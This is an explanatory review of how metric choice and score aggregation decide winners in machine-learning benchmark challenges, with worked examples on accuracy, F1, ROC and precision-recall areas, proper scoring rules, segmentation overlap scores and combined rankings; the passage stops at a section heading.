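# Choosing evaluation metrics for benchmark challenges: how one scoring metric can hide different aspects of model performance

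## How a scoring metric turns predictions into a winner

A benchmark challenge is a contest in which many teams attempt the same task and the organisers rank them by a score announced in advance. Escalante and Kruchinina, in *Academic Competitions*, trace the format to the British Longitude Act of 1714, which offered a prize for a way of finding longitude to within half a degree. Such contests are now routine in machine learning. In the 2000s Netflix offered a million dollars for improving on its own recommendation method, and the winning team beat it by about 10%. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for protein structure models that had far outperformed all earlier methods in CASP, a challenge running since 1994.

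Challenge organisers define what counts as doing well by choosing a metric, a rule that turns predictions and reference answers into a number. Any metric measures some aspects of performance, such as finding the cases that matter or reporting well-calibrated confidence, and ignores others. Two reasonable metrics can therefore produce different winners from the same predictions. The choice also influences what teams build, because the metric "produces the value that everybody is trying to optimize" (Pavão, *How to judge a competition*).

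*Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) defines a challenge as a skill-based scientific contest of limited duration that ends with a full ranking of the participants by a pre-defined metric. A continuing benchmark has no end date, so researchers can keep testing new methods on it under the same conditions, sometimes for decades. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, still has a public leaderboard, although current methods classify about 99.87% of its digits correctly.

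A high score means little without a baseline to compare it with. A baseline is a deliberately simple method, such as always predicting the average, that any serious entry should beat. Pavão advises organisers to let only teams that outperform the baselines into the final round. The ranking scheme is the full procedure for turning the metric's values on single cases into final places, including averaging, weights, and the treatment of ties and missing results.

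### From a submitted file to a final place

Suppose a challenge asks teams to predict from medical records which patients have a certain disease. The organisers divide the records into three parts. They publish the first part with the diagnoses, and teams use it to build their methods. They withhold the diagnoses for the second part, but teams can upload predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard, usually many times during the contest. Scores on the third part, the hidden test set, decide the result, and only the organisers can see them until the contest closes.

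Organisers use the hidden set because repeated feedback leaks information. A team that submits often enough can tune its method to the patients behind the public leaderboard and rise in the rankings without getting better at diagnosis. Pavão cites a study of 120 Kaggle competitions in which this kind of overfitting was uncommon. This may be because the precaution works or because teams exploit the feedback less than they could. Some organisers also ask for code instead of predictions and run it themselves, which keeps the test records from participants and lets the organisers cap the computing power each entry uses.

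When the contest closes, a scoring program compares each of the team's predictions with the true diagnosis. In the simplest arrangement every patient yields one value, for instance 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error, and the program averages the values. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this average as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

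where *f* is the team's method, *xᵢ* the record of patient *i*, *yᵢ* the true diagnosis, ℓ the metric and *n* the number of test patients. The average estimates how the method would do on new patients from the same population. For the estimate to hold, the test patients must have played no part in building the method, they must be independent draws from that population, and there must be enough of them. Pavão repeats a rule of thumb for the last condition: divide 100 by the error rate of the best method. If the best entry errs on 5% of patients, the organisers need about 2,000.

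When a challenge uses one metric and one dataset, the organisers rank entries by their average scores. The margins can be small. In the Global Wheat Detection challenge on Kaggle, the third team finished 0.0001 ahead of the fourth, and only the top three shared the $15,000 prize. When each entry receives several scores, the organisers also have to choose how to combine them, and that choice can change the result. Pavão gives a table of three entries with four scores each. The first entry wins by mean score, with 0.625 against 0.600 for each of the others, but all three tie by average rank.

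### The question, the ability, the metric and the loss

A method's "performance" can mean at least four different things, though people often speak of it as a single quantity. The ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, shows how they diverge.

To find out whether computer vision was making progress, researchers wanted to measure how well methods could name what a photograph shows, for photographs in general. They used the "top-5" rule, under which a method made five guesses from a list of 1,000 classes and was counted correct if the one official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule measures the ability only loosely. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" earn full marks. A list with two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox and a street sign earns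 nothing, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street.

The fourth thing is the loss, the quantity that a team's training procedure lowers step by step. The loss need not be the metric, and often it can't be. Accuracy, for example, changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong, so it gives no slope to follow to a training algorithm that works by small adjustments. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) notes that practitioners rarely optimise accuracy directly and generally train on smooth substitutes such as squared error or log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A team can therefore lower its loss without rising in the ranking.

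Freiesleben and Zezulka describe getting from a score to a claim about the world as a series of inferences, each needing its own support. On ImageNet, the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, the same models did about 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which methods are better but are weak evidence of error rates on images in general.

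The model with the best score may not be the most useful one. GraphCast was the first machine learning model to beat a leading operational weather forecasting system on several metrics of the benchmark WeatherBench. Models of this kind often hedge at longer horizons by producing smooth, blurry forecasts, and the usual metrics tend to under-penalise errors on storms. An energy company or a flood agency therefore could not tell from the leaderboard which model would best suit its needs.

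Goodhart's law holds that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks, arguing that a score is informative only while it correlates with the underlying ability, and that optimising for the score, as competing teams do, weakens the correlation. In the extreme case, called metric gaming, a team raises its score without improving the ability at all. A hidden test set stops teams from fitting particular cases, but it doesn't prevent this sort of gaming, because a trick that exploits the scoring rule works just as well on unseen cases.

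### A worked example with 1,000 patients

In the medical challenge, the hidden test set might contain 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Three teams each enter a method. Method A correctly flags 90 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 180 healthy ones. Method B correctly flags 50 and wrongly flags 18. Method C flags nobody.

Four common metrics summarise these results:

- Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the method classifies correctly.
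- Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of the ill whom the method finds.
- Specificity is the share of the healthy whom the method leaves alone.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged patients who really are ill. In counts, it equals 2 × (ill found) ÷ (2 × ill found + ill missed + false alarms).

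| Method | Ill found | Ill missed | False alarms | Healthy left alone | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 | 81% | 90% | 80% | 0.49 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 18 | 882 | 93.2% | 50% | 98% | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The four metrics rank the methods in four different orders, and each method comes first on at least one metric. Method C detects none of the sick patients, yet its accuracy is nine points higher than A's. This happens because 900 of the 1,000 patients are healthy, so a method that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate. C is in effect this baseline, and A's 81% looks respectable only to a reader who does not know the baseline's score.

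Meteorologists argued over how to score forecasts in 1884, after John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental forecasts, each predicting "tornado" or "no tornado" for a district. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the counts: 28 tornadoes forecast correctly, 23 missed, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley's forecasts were therefore 96.6% correct, but within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. Gilbert proposed a replacement score, on which Finley's forecasts earned 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another, equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one, on which they earned 0.523.

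Researchers still commonly use accuracy despite this lesson. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers, with a share above 50%. They also prove that using accuracy assumes every error is equally bad. In the example, that means treating a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm.

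To drop the assumption, let a missed case cost *r* times as much as a false alarm, and count the cost of each method in units of one false alarm:

- A costs 10*r* + 180.
- B costs 50*r* + 18.
- C costs 100*r*.

A beats B when 10*r* + 180 is less than 50*r* + 18, which happens when *r* exceeds 4.05. B is best between 0.36 and 4.05. Below 0.36, where a false alarm is at least roughly three times as bad as a missed case, flagging nobody is best. Accuracy corresponds to *r* = 1, so B scores highest on it. By the same calculation, Finley's forecasts beat never forecasting a tornado when a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

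The level of risk at which doctors order further tests helps indicate which value of *r* is right. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, give the example of a doctor who would order a biopsy once the risk of cancer reaches 10%. At that threshold the odds of cancer are one to nine, which implies that delaying a cancer diagnosis is nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. With *r* = 9, the weighted errors total 270 for A, 468 for B and 900 for C, so A wins easily. A doctor who waited for a risk of 25% would imply *r* = 3, and B would win.

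F1 ranks C last, but it is not a neutral compromise. Assel and Vickers calculated F1 for hypothetical cancer tests in a population where 20% have the disease. F1 was highest, at 60%, for a test that finds only 60% of cancers, and was 48% for a test that finds 99% of them. For a doctor who would order a biopsy at a risk of 5–10%, the second test is clearly better, even after counting the extra biopsies. F1 ignores healthy patients who are correctly dismissed, but it still applies a fixed trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, which differs from the one this doctor would make.

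The value of *r* depends on what happens after the prediction: how dangerous the untreated disease is, how unpleasant the follow-up test is, and how patients weigh the two. More data on the 1,000 patients would therefore not reveal it. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, accordingly allows a tool to favour sensitivity when doctors use it for screening and specificity when they use it for triage. Challenge organisers make the same judgement, knowingly or not, whenever they fix a metric.

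How much the choice of metric matters in real contests is partly an empirical question, and different kinds of evidence address different parts of it. Mathematical analysis can prove how a metric treats any set of predictions, but not how often the awkward cases arise. Audits of past challenges show which metrics organisers chose and how easily the published rankings shift. Re-scoring the same predictions with a new metric isolates the metric's effect, but cannot show what teams would have built if they had aimed at that metric from the start. Following one contest through successive editions comes closer to showing how teams adapt, but it is a single case. One example is the Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predict how cells respond to genetic changes. Leaderboards for language models show what happens when one number summarises many abilities. Expert guidance is useful, but it records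 what experienced organisers recommend rather than measuring what works.

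## Mathematical analysis of single metrics: what each score rewards and ignores

A metric's formula determines which prediction has the best expected score when a team is unsure of the outcome. Statisticians can work this out before anyone enters the challenge, and the answer holds for every dataset. Common metrics reward quite different predictions, even when teams are told only to "predict the outcome".

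### The ideal answer behind a metric

Suppose a quantity will be 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, and a team that knows these odds has to submit a single number. Squared error penalises the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. Predicting 4 gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × 6² = 24, while predicting 0 gives 0.4 × 10² = 40. Absolute error penalises the gap itself, which reverses the ranking. Predicting 4 now gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8, while predicting 0 gives 0.4 × 10 = 4.

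The value 4 is the mean outcome. For any prediction *x*, the expected squared error is 24 + (*x* − 4)², which is smallest at *x* = 4. The value 0 is the median, the point with at least half of the probability on or below it and at least half on or above it. For predictions between 0 and 10, the expected absolute error is 4 + 0.2*x*, which increases as *x* rises from 0. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that squared error rewards predicting the mean and absolute error rewards predicting the median, whatever the probabilities.

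The two can differ widely when outcomes are lopsided. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price that usually stays near zero and occasionally jumps. One forecaster knew the process exactly and predicted the true mean each day. An optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. Gneiting scored all three on four metrics, and lower scores are better on each. Absolute percentage error divides the size of the error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the prediction.

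| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The informed forecaster loses on three of the four metrics, and on two of them to someone who predicts 0.05 every day. The forecaster's knowledge is sound, but the median of this process is only 0.455 times the mean. When the forecaster reports the median instead of the mean, the absolute error drops to 0.86, the best of all. Absolute percentage error divides by the outcome, and some outcomes are so close to zero that an ordinary gap becomes an enormous error. The best strategy is therefore to predict a number as close to zero as the rules allow. In three of the surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents in businesses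 and organisations used this metric.

Statisticians call a metric consistent for a target, such as the mean, if reporting that target always gives the best expected score, whatever probabilities the forecaster believes. Many metrics can share a target. The ones consistent for the mean all have the form

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x)$$

where *x* is the prediction, *y* the outcome and φ a convex function, one that curves upwards. Choosing φ(*y*) = *y*² gives squared error. Some targets have no consistent metric at all. One is conditional value-at-risk, which banks use to describe the average loss on their worst days.

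A mismatch between the quantity being forecast and the metric can change the ranking of good forecasters. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five forecasters who predict when an event will happen. When they submit means, the best forecaster has a lower squared error than the runner-up (0.987 vs. 1.229) but a higher absolute error (0.729 vs. 0.706). When they submit medians instead, the best forecaster has the lower absolute error (0.686 vs. 0.754).

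Gneiting therefore advises organisers of forecasting competitions either to announce the metric in advance or to name the target they want. If they use several metrics with different targets, they should let each team submit a separate prediction for each metric, because no single prediction can be ideal for all of them. Gneiting's example of this problem is the US Census Bureau, which planned to evaluate its population estimates by both squared error and absolute percentage error.

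### Why squared error favours blurred predictions

When the location of an event is uncertain, the mean of the possible outcomes can be something that never happens. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on exactly one of five towns, and a forecaster has no idea which. The forecaster could draw a realistic map, with 10 mm on one town and none on the others. One time in five, the map is right and has no error. Otherwise it is off by 10 mm at two towns, the one where it predicted rain and the one where rain fell, for a total squared error of 200. Its expected squared error is 160.

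A map with 2 mm on every town shows drizzle across the whole region, which cannot occur in this example, yet its error is always 8² + 4 × 2² = 80, half that of the realistic map. Even a map with no rain anywhere does better than the realistic one, with an error of 100. Meteorologists call this the double penalty because a forecast that puts a real storm in the wrong place is penalized once for the rain it missed and again for the rain it predicted where none fell.

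Absolute error does not solve the problem. Rain is unlikely at any one town, so the median is zero everywhere, and the dry map scores best, with an error of 10 against 16 for each of the other two. Neither metric gives the best score to the map that looks like real weather, because both compare the maps town by town and ignore the pattern across towns.

The drizzle map is the correct mean, and someone who wants to know the expected rainfall in one town should prefer it. But a flood agency needs to know that 10 mm will fall somewhere. The same arithmetic helps explain why models like GraphCast produce smooth long-range forecasts and why the average outcome is a strong baseline in cell biology. Some organisers add a score that penalises blur. The Virtual Cell Challenge, for example, checked whether each prediction was closer to the outcome it was meant to predict than to other outcomes.

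### Scoring stated probabilities

Another remedy is to let teams state their uncertainty. A forecaster who can write "20% chance of rain" for each town does not need to forecast a compromise amount that hides this doubt. The metric must then be a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

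The two best-known strictly proper rules for yes-or-no events are the Brier score and log loss. Let *p* be the stated probability and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\,y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

and the organisers average over cases, with lower values better. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second is a fine for misreporting, and it vanishes only when *p* equals *q*. This is squared error again: the mean of an outcome coded as 0 or 1 is simply its probability.

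Absolute error is not a proper score for probability forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and states *p* expects an absolute error of 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This falls as *p* rises, so they minimize their expected error by stating *p* = 1. A challenge that scored probabilities this way would reward teams for rounding every forecast to 0 or 1.

Proper rules can still rank imperfect forecasters differently, so choosing between the Brier score and log loss means deciding how heavily to penalise an overconfident mistake. Suppose one entry gives a probability of 0.9 to the actual outcome in 99 cases and 0.0001 in the hundredth, while a more cautious entry gives 0.85 every time. The first entry has the better Brier score (0.020 against 0.023) because a single mistake can add at most 1 to the total before averaging. The cautious entry has the better log loss (0.163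 against 0.196) because the first entry's confident error adds 9.2 to its total. Log loss is infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens.

Gneiting proves that any consistent metric can also serve as a proper scoring rule for a full probability distribution, by scoring a summary of the distribution such as its mean. Under such a rule, a team can't expect to improve its score by misreporting the distribution it believes, but misreporting may not worsen the score either. If only the mean is scored, a team could report the right mean with a very wrong spread and lose nothing.

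### What the ROC area hides

Good probabilities need two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a method is well calibrated, about 20% of the events it gives a 20% chance will happen. Discrimination is how well a method's scores separate cases with different outcomes. In the example with 1,000 patients, a method that gave every patient a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated, since 100 of them are ill, but it would have no discrimination. The Brier score and log loss respond to both qualities. The area under the ROC curve, one of the most popular metrics in medicine and machine learning, responds only to discrimination.

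That metric starts from a curve. A method that gives each patient a score needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions, and lowering the threshold finds more of the ill while flagging more of the healthy. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, the share of healthy patients flagged, for every possible threshold. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the area under it as

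$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

where *t* is the score of a randomly chosen ill patient and FPR(*t*) the share of healthy patients who score higher. Ties aside, the area is therefore the probability that a random ill patient scores above a random healthy one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

The ROC area depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two ill patients have stated risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Five of the six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient are in the right order, so the area is 0.83. Dividing every risk by ten leaves the order and the area unchanged, but the stated risks become far too low, and the Brier score more than doubles, from 0.16 to 0.35. Any other distortion that preserves the order also leaves the area unchanged.

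Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. If a clinic has 50 appointments and calls in the patients with the highest scores, it needs only the order. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk reaches 10% needs accurate risk values. The highest of the shrunken risks is 9%, so this doctor would order no biopsies.

When one method's ROC curve lies above another's at every point, the first method is better at every threshold. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) calls this dominance the only objective way to rank ROC curves. Curves often cross, however, and comparing the methods' discrimination by the area under each curve then involves a choice about how much weight to give different thresholds.

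### Rare positives and the precision-recall dispute

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compare two populations in which a method flags half of the ill and 16% of the healthy. The method's point on the ROC curve is the same in both, but the share of flagged people who are ill differs. Among 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people, it correctly flags 500 and wrongly flags 160, so about three-quarters of the people it flags are ill. With 1,000 ill and 10,000 healthy people, it wrongly flags 1,600, and only about a quarter of those flagged are ill.

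A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (sensitivity), shows the difference. The area under it is close to the average precision, the mean of the precision values at each true positive in the ranked list. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of positives in the data, so a value of 0.10 is no better than chance if one case in ten is positive but impressive if one in a thousand is.

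Researchers disagree about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall because people who use a method's alarms want to know how many are correct. They also simulated two methods with the same ROC area, 0.8, one of which was much better among its highest-scored cases. That method had the larger precision-recall area.

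They then rescored five tools that search for genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. On two test sets, the tool with the highest ROC area did not have the highest precision-recall area. On the first set, with 819 positives and 11,060 negatives, MiRFinder had the highest ROC area (0.992 to miPred's 0.991), but miPred had the highest precision-recall area (0.976 to MiRFinder's 0.945). On a harder set, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest ROC area (0.886 to MiRFinder's 0.772), but MiRFinder had the highest precision-recall area (0.106 to RNAmicro's 0.054).

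Defenders of the ROC area see its insensitivity to the rarity of positives as a strength. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three methods of fixed skill on data in which positives made up 50%, 10% or 1% of cases. Each method's typical ROC area stayed constant, but its precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline or dividing by it did not remove the effect, because the size of the change depends on the method. They argue that the ROC area describes the method itself, while the precision-recall area also reflects the particular dataset. For users who care mainly about the top of the list, they recommend the ROC area up to a false positive rate of 10%, which did separate methods like Saito and Rehmsmeier's pair.

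McDermott and colleagues locate the real difference elsewhere. They write the precision-recall area as

$$\text{PR area} = 1 - P(\text{negative})\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

The new element is division by the share of all cases that score above *t*. That share is small near the top of the list, so false positives there weigh more.

For example, a method might rank six patients, from highest score to lowest, as healthy, ill, healthy, healthy, healthy, ill. In two places, at the top and at the bottom, a healthy patient ranks just above an ill one. Swapping either pair raises the ROC area from 0.375 to 0.5. Swapping the top pair raises average precision from 0.42 to 0.67, but swapping the bottom pair raises it only to 0.45. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, every such swap raises the ROC area by the same amount, while swaps at higher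 scores raise the precision-recall area more.

The choice of metric should then depend on how the model will be used. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive, for example when a laboratory can afford to test only the most promising drug molecules. For early cancer screening they recommend the ROC area, because the patients that screening misses have low scores, and the precision-recall area gives low scores the least weight. They also prefer the ROC area when the method's eventual use is still unknown.

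They also raise a fairness concern when positives are more common in one group of people than in another, because the high scores then come mostly from that group, as do the corrections that raise the precision-recall area most. In one simulation, with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, they repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly and kept the best of 15 shuffles. Selecting by precision-recall area worsened the ordering within the group with 1% positives, while selecting by ROC area improved the ordering in both groups. The effect was milder on four real datasets, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives.

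Many researchers treat the opposite view as settled. With the help of a language model, McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 asserting that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still warns that the ROC area can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because even many false alarms amount to a low rate when there are huge numbers of negatives. That warning is fair for someone reading one value in isolation, but it matters less in a ranking, which depends on the order of the scores.

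In a single challenge, every entry faces the same test cases and so the same share of positives. The ROC area's stability when that share changes helps organisers compare results across datasets or editions, but it is no reason to prefer the ROC area for ranking one set of entries. That choice depends mainly on how much extra weight the top of the list deserves. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of screening for a rare heart condition, selects models by average precision because a screening tool operates at the top of the list, and reports the ROC area alongside. However, *Resolving power* (2023) points out that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small or positives are very rare, so a narrow win on the area under them may be luck.

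### Scores for outlined regions

In many medical imaging challenges, teams outline an organ or a tumour, and the organisers compare the result with an expert's outline. Write *A* for the predicted region, *B* for the reference region, and |·| for area, counted in pixels. The two standard overlap metrics are

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

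Dice is twice the area that two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Dice is the F1 score applied to pixels, so it also ignores true negatives, which here are the background pixels outside both regions.

Normalised surface distance (NSD) compares boundaries instead. Let *S_A* and *S_B* be the two outlines, *d* the distance from a point to the nearest point of the other outline, and τ a tolerance that the organisers set. Then

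$$\text{NSD} = \frac{|\{p \in S_A : d(p, S_B) \le \tau\}| + |\{p \in S_B : d(p, S_A) \le \tau\}|}{|S_A| + |S_B|}$$

where |·| now measures length. Despite its name, NSD is a share, and higher is better: it is 1 when every part of each outline lies within the tolerance of the other.

Dice depends heavily on the size of the object. Suppose a method outlines a square perfectly but places it one pixel too far to the right. Dice is 0.99 if the square is 100 pixels wide, 0.90 if it is 10 pixels wide, and 0.50 if it is 2 pixels wide. The error is the same each time, and NSD with a tolerance of one pixel is 1 in all three cases. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) lists this sensitivity among the common traps in evaluating image analysis. A team's average Dice can therefore drop just because a test set contains more small tumours.

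The size effect also occurs within a single image. If a scan contains one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 10, a method that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one gets a Dice score of 0.995. A doctor checking whether the cancer has spread would consider missing the small tumour a serious failure. Dice also penalises an outline that is too large less than one that is too small by the same number of pixels. For an organ of 100 pixels, a prediction that covers it and adds 20 scores 0.91, while one that leaves out 20 scores 0.89.

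Dice does not measure boundary shape. Suppose the reference organ is a square of 20 by 20 pixels. One method misses a strip one pixel wide along the left side, and another misses a strip of the same width through the middle, cutting the organ in two. Each misses 20 pixels, so each has a Dice of 0.974. With a tolerance of one pixel, NSD is 1 for the first method and about 0.82 for the second, because the two new edges in the middle are far from any true boundary.

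NSD treats every part of an outline outside the tolerance the same, whether it is two pixels off or two hundred. The score also depends on the tolerance τ, and a large enough value can make every entry look perfect. Software packages extract boundaries from pixels differently, and Reinke and colleagues note that this can change the values of boundary-based metrics.

Dice and IoU look like two independent checks, but each determines the other:

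$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{Dice}}{2 - \text{Dice}}$$

IoU rises whenever Dice does, so the two always rank entries the same way on a single image. Reinke and colleagues therefore say that using both adds no information. But the two rankings can differ once organisers average scores over images. Suppose one entry has Dice values of 0.5 and 0.9 on two images, and a steadier rival has 0.7 and 0.71. The rival wins on mean Dice, 0.705 to 0.700. The corresponding IoU values are 0.333 and 0.818 for the first entry and 0.538 and 0.550 for the rival, so the first entry wins on mean IoU, 0.576 to 0.544.

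The reversal happens because converting Dice to IoU stretches the top of the scale. Going from a Dice of 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.28 to IoU, while going from 0.7 to 0.5 subtracts only 0.21. Mean IoU therefore favours entries that are excellent on some images and poor on others more than mean Dice does. Organisers who choose between the two metrics are also deciding how much to reward consistency across images, probably without meaning to.

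### The Tile, a map of two-class scores

Accuracy, sensitivity, precision and F1 all come from the same four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *The Tile*, show that they also belong to a single family,

$$R_{a,b} = \frac{(1-a)\,\text{TN} + a\,\text{TP}}{(1-a)\,\text{TN} + (1-b)\,\text{FP} + b\,\text{FN} + a\,\text{TP}}$$

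Both *a* and *b* run from 0 to 1. The higher *a* is, the more credit a method gets for finding positives compared with correctly dismissing negatives. The higher *b* is, the more a missed positive counts compared with a false alarm. Each pair of values is a point on a square map called the Tile.

Accuracy is at the centre of the map, where all outcomes count equally. The corners are specificity at (0, 0), sensitivity at (1, 1), precision at (1, 0), and negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are correct) at (0, 1). F1 is halfway up the right-hand edge, where *a* = 1 and true negatives don't count. IoU ranks models in the same order as F1 and is at the same point.

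The three methods for the 1,000 patients show how to read it. Along the diagonal from specificity to sensitivity, *a* equals *b*, and the denominator is 900(1 − *a*) + 100*a* for every method, so the ranking depends only on the weighted errors. A missed illness counts *a*/(1 − *a*) times as much as a false alarm, which is the ratio *r* from the earlier cost calculation. Method C, which flags nobody, ranks first up to *a* = 0.26. Method B ranks first from there to 0.80, and Method A, which finds 90 of the 100 ill patients, ranks first above that.

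Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Understanding Performances of Two-Class Classifiers*, drew such a map for 74 published models that label the pixels of street scenes. They reduced the task to separating objects that might move, such as people and cars, from the background. Only four models rank first anywhere on the Tile. One of them, SETR, never ranks below 14th, while two of the other three rank poorly where missed objects count heavily. An engineer who knows which errors matter can use the map to find the best model, and might reasonably choose SETR otherwise.

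The best point on the map for a piece of software depends on its job. Zakharova, Bouwmans and colleagues (2026), in *Event Detection in Videos*, give the example of a system that matches faces from a camera. When an airport uses it to look for wanted people, a missed match lets the target through, while a false alarm takes up a few seconds of an operator's time. When it controls the door of a secure building, a false match admits an intruder, and a missed match makes an employee try again. Zakharova and colleagues worry that a field that always optimises F1 will neglect methods that suit other uses. They urge organisers to publish all four counts for every entry, because papers that report only precision, recall and F1 leave out the true negatives and limit readers to the map's right-hand edge.

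The Tile covers only yes-or-no decisions, so it cannot show calibration or boundary quality. It is also impossible to draw for more than two classes, because three classes would need seven dimensions.

Piérard and colleagues also generated 10,000 random sets of results and found that small changes in *a* and *b* made little difference to the rankings. Real entries are not random, however. An entry that makes fewer errors of both kinds than all its rivals comes first everywhere on the Tile, so the choice among these scores doesn't affect who wins. But the choice can decide the winner when one leading entry misses fewer cases and another raises fewer false alarms. We would need the results of actual challenges to find out which situation is more common.

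## Mathematical analysis of combined scores: how several metrics become one ranking

A single metric rarely covers everything organisers care about, so many challenges use several. The results form a table with one row per entry and one column per metric, or per task if the challenge has several tasks. To name a winner, the organisers have to turn this table into a single ranking, and reasonable methods can produce different rankings.

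### Six ways to rank the same table

Suppose three entries receive scores from 0 to 100 on five metrics, and higher is better on each.

| Entry | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Metric 4 | Metric 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 99 |
| Y | 40 | 40 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Z | 70 | 60 | 71 | 71 | 80 |

Organisers could use any of these schemes:

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With equal weights this amounts to the mean, and X wins with 72.6 to Z's 70.4 and Y's 59.2.
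- A normalised sum first puts the metrics on a common scale, for instance by giving the worst entry on each metric 0 and the best entry 1. Z then wins with an average of 0.74 to X's 0.55 and Y's 0.40.
- The median takes each entry's middle score. Y wins with 72 to Z's 71 and X's 55.
- Mean rank averages each entry's places on the five metrics, so lower is better. Z wins with 1.8 to X's 2.0 and Y's 2.2.
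- Pairwise comparison takes two entries at a time and favours the one that leads on more metrics. Z beats both X and Y by three metrics to two.
- A primary metric with tie-breakers ranks entries on one metric and consults the others only in a tie. X wins if metric 1 is primary, Z if it is metric 2, and Y if it is metric 3.

Each of the three entries wins under at least one scheme. X is outstanding on two metrics and mediocre on the rest, while Z does not rank last on any metric.

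A primary metric is easy to understand, but the smallest lead on it outweighs any lead on the other metrics. Organisers might soften this by treating close scores as ties, but that can make the ranking circular. Suppose three entries score 0.800, 0.795 and 0.790 on the primary metric, gaps below 0.006 count as ties, and the tie-breaking metric puts the three in the opposite order. The second entry then beats the first and the third beats the second, both on the tie-breaker. But the first beats the third on the primary metric, because their gap is 0.010.

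### Units and spread as hidden weights

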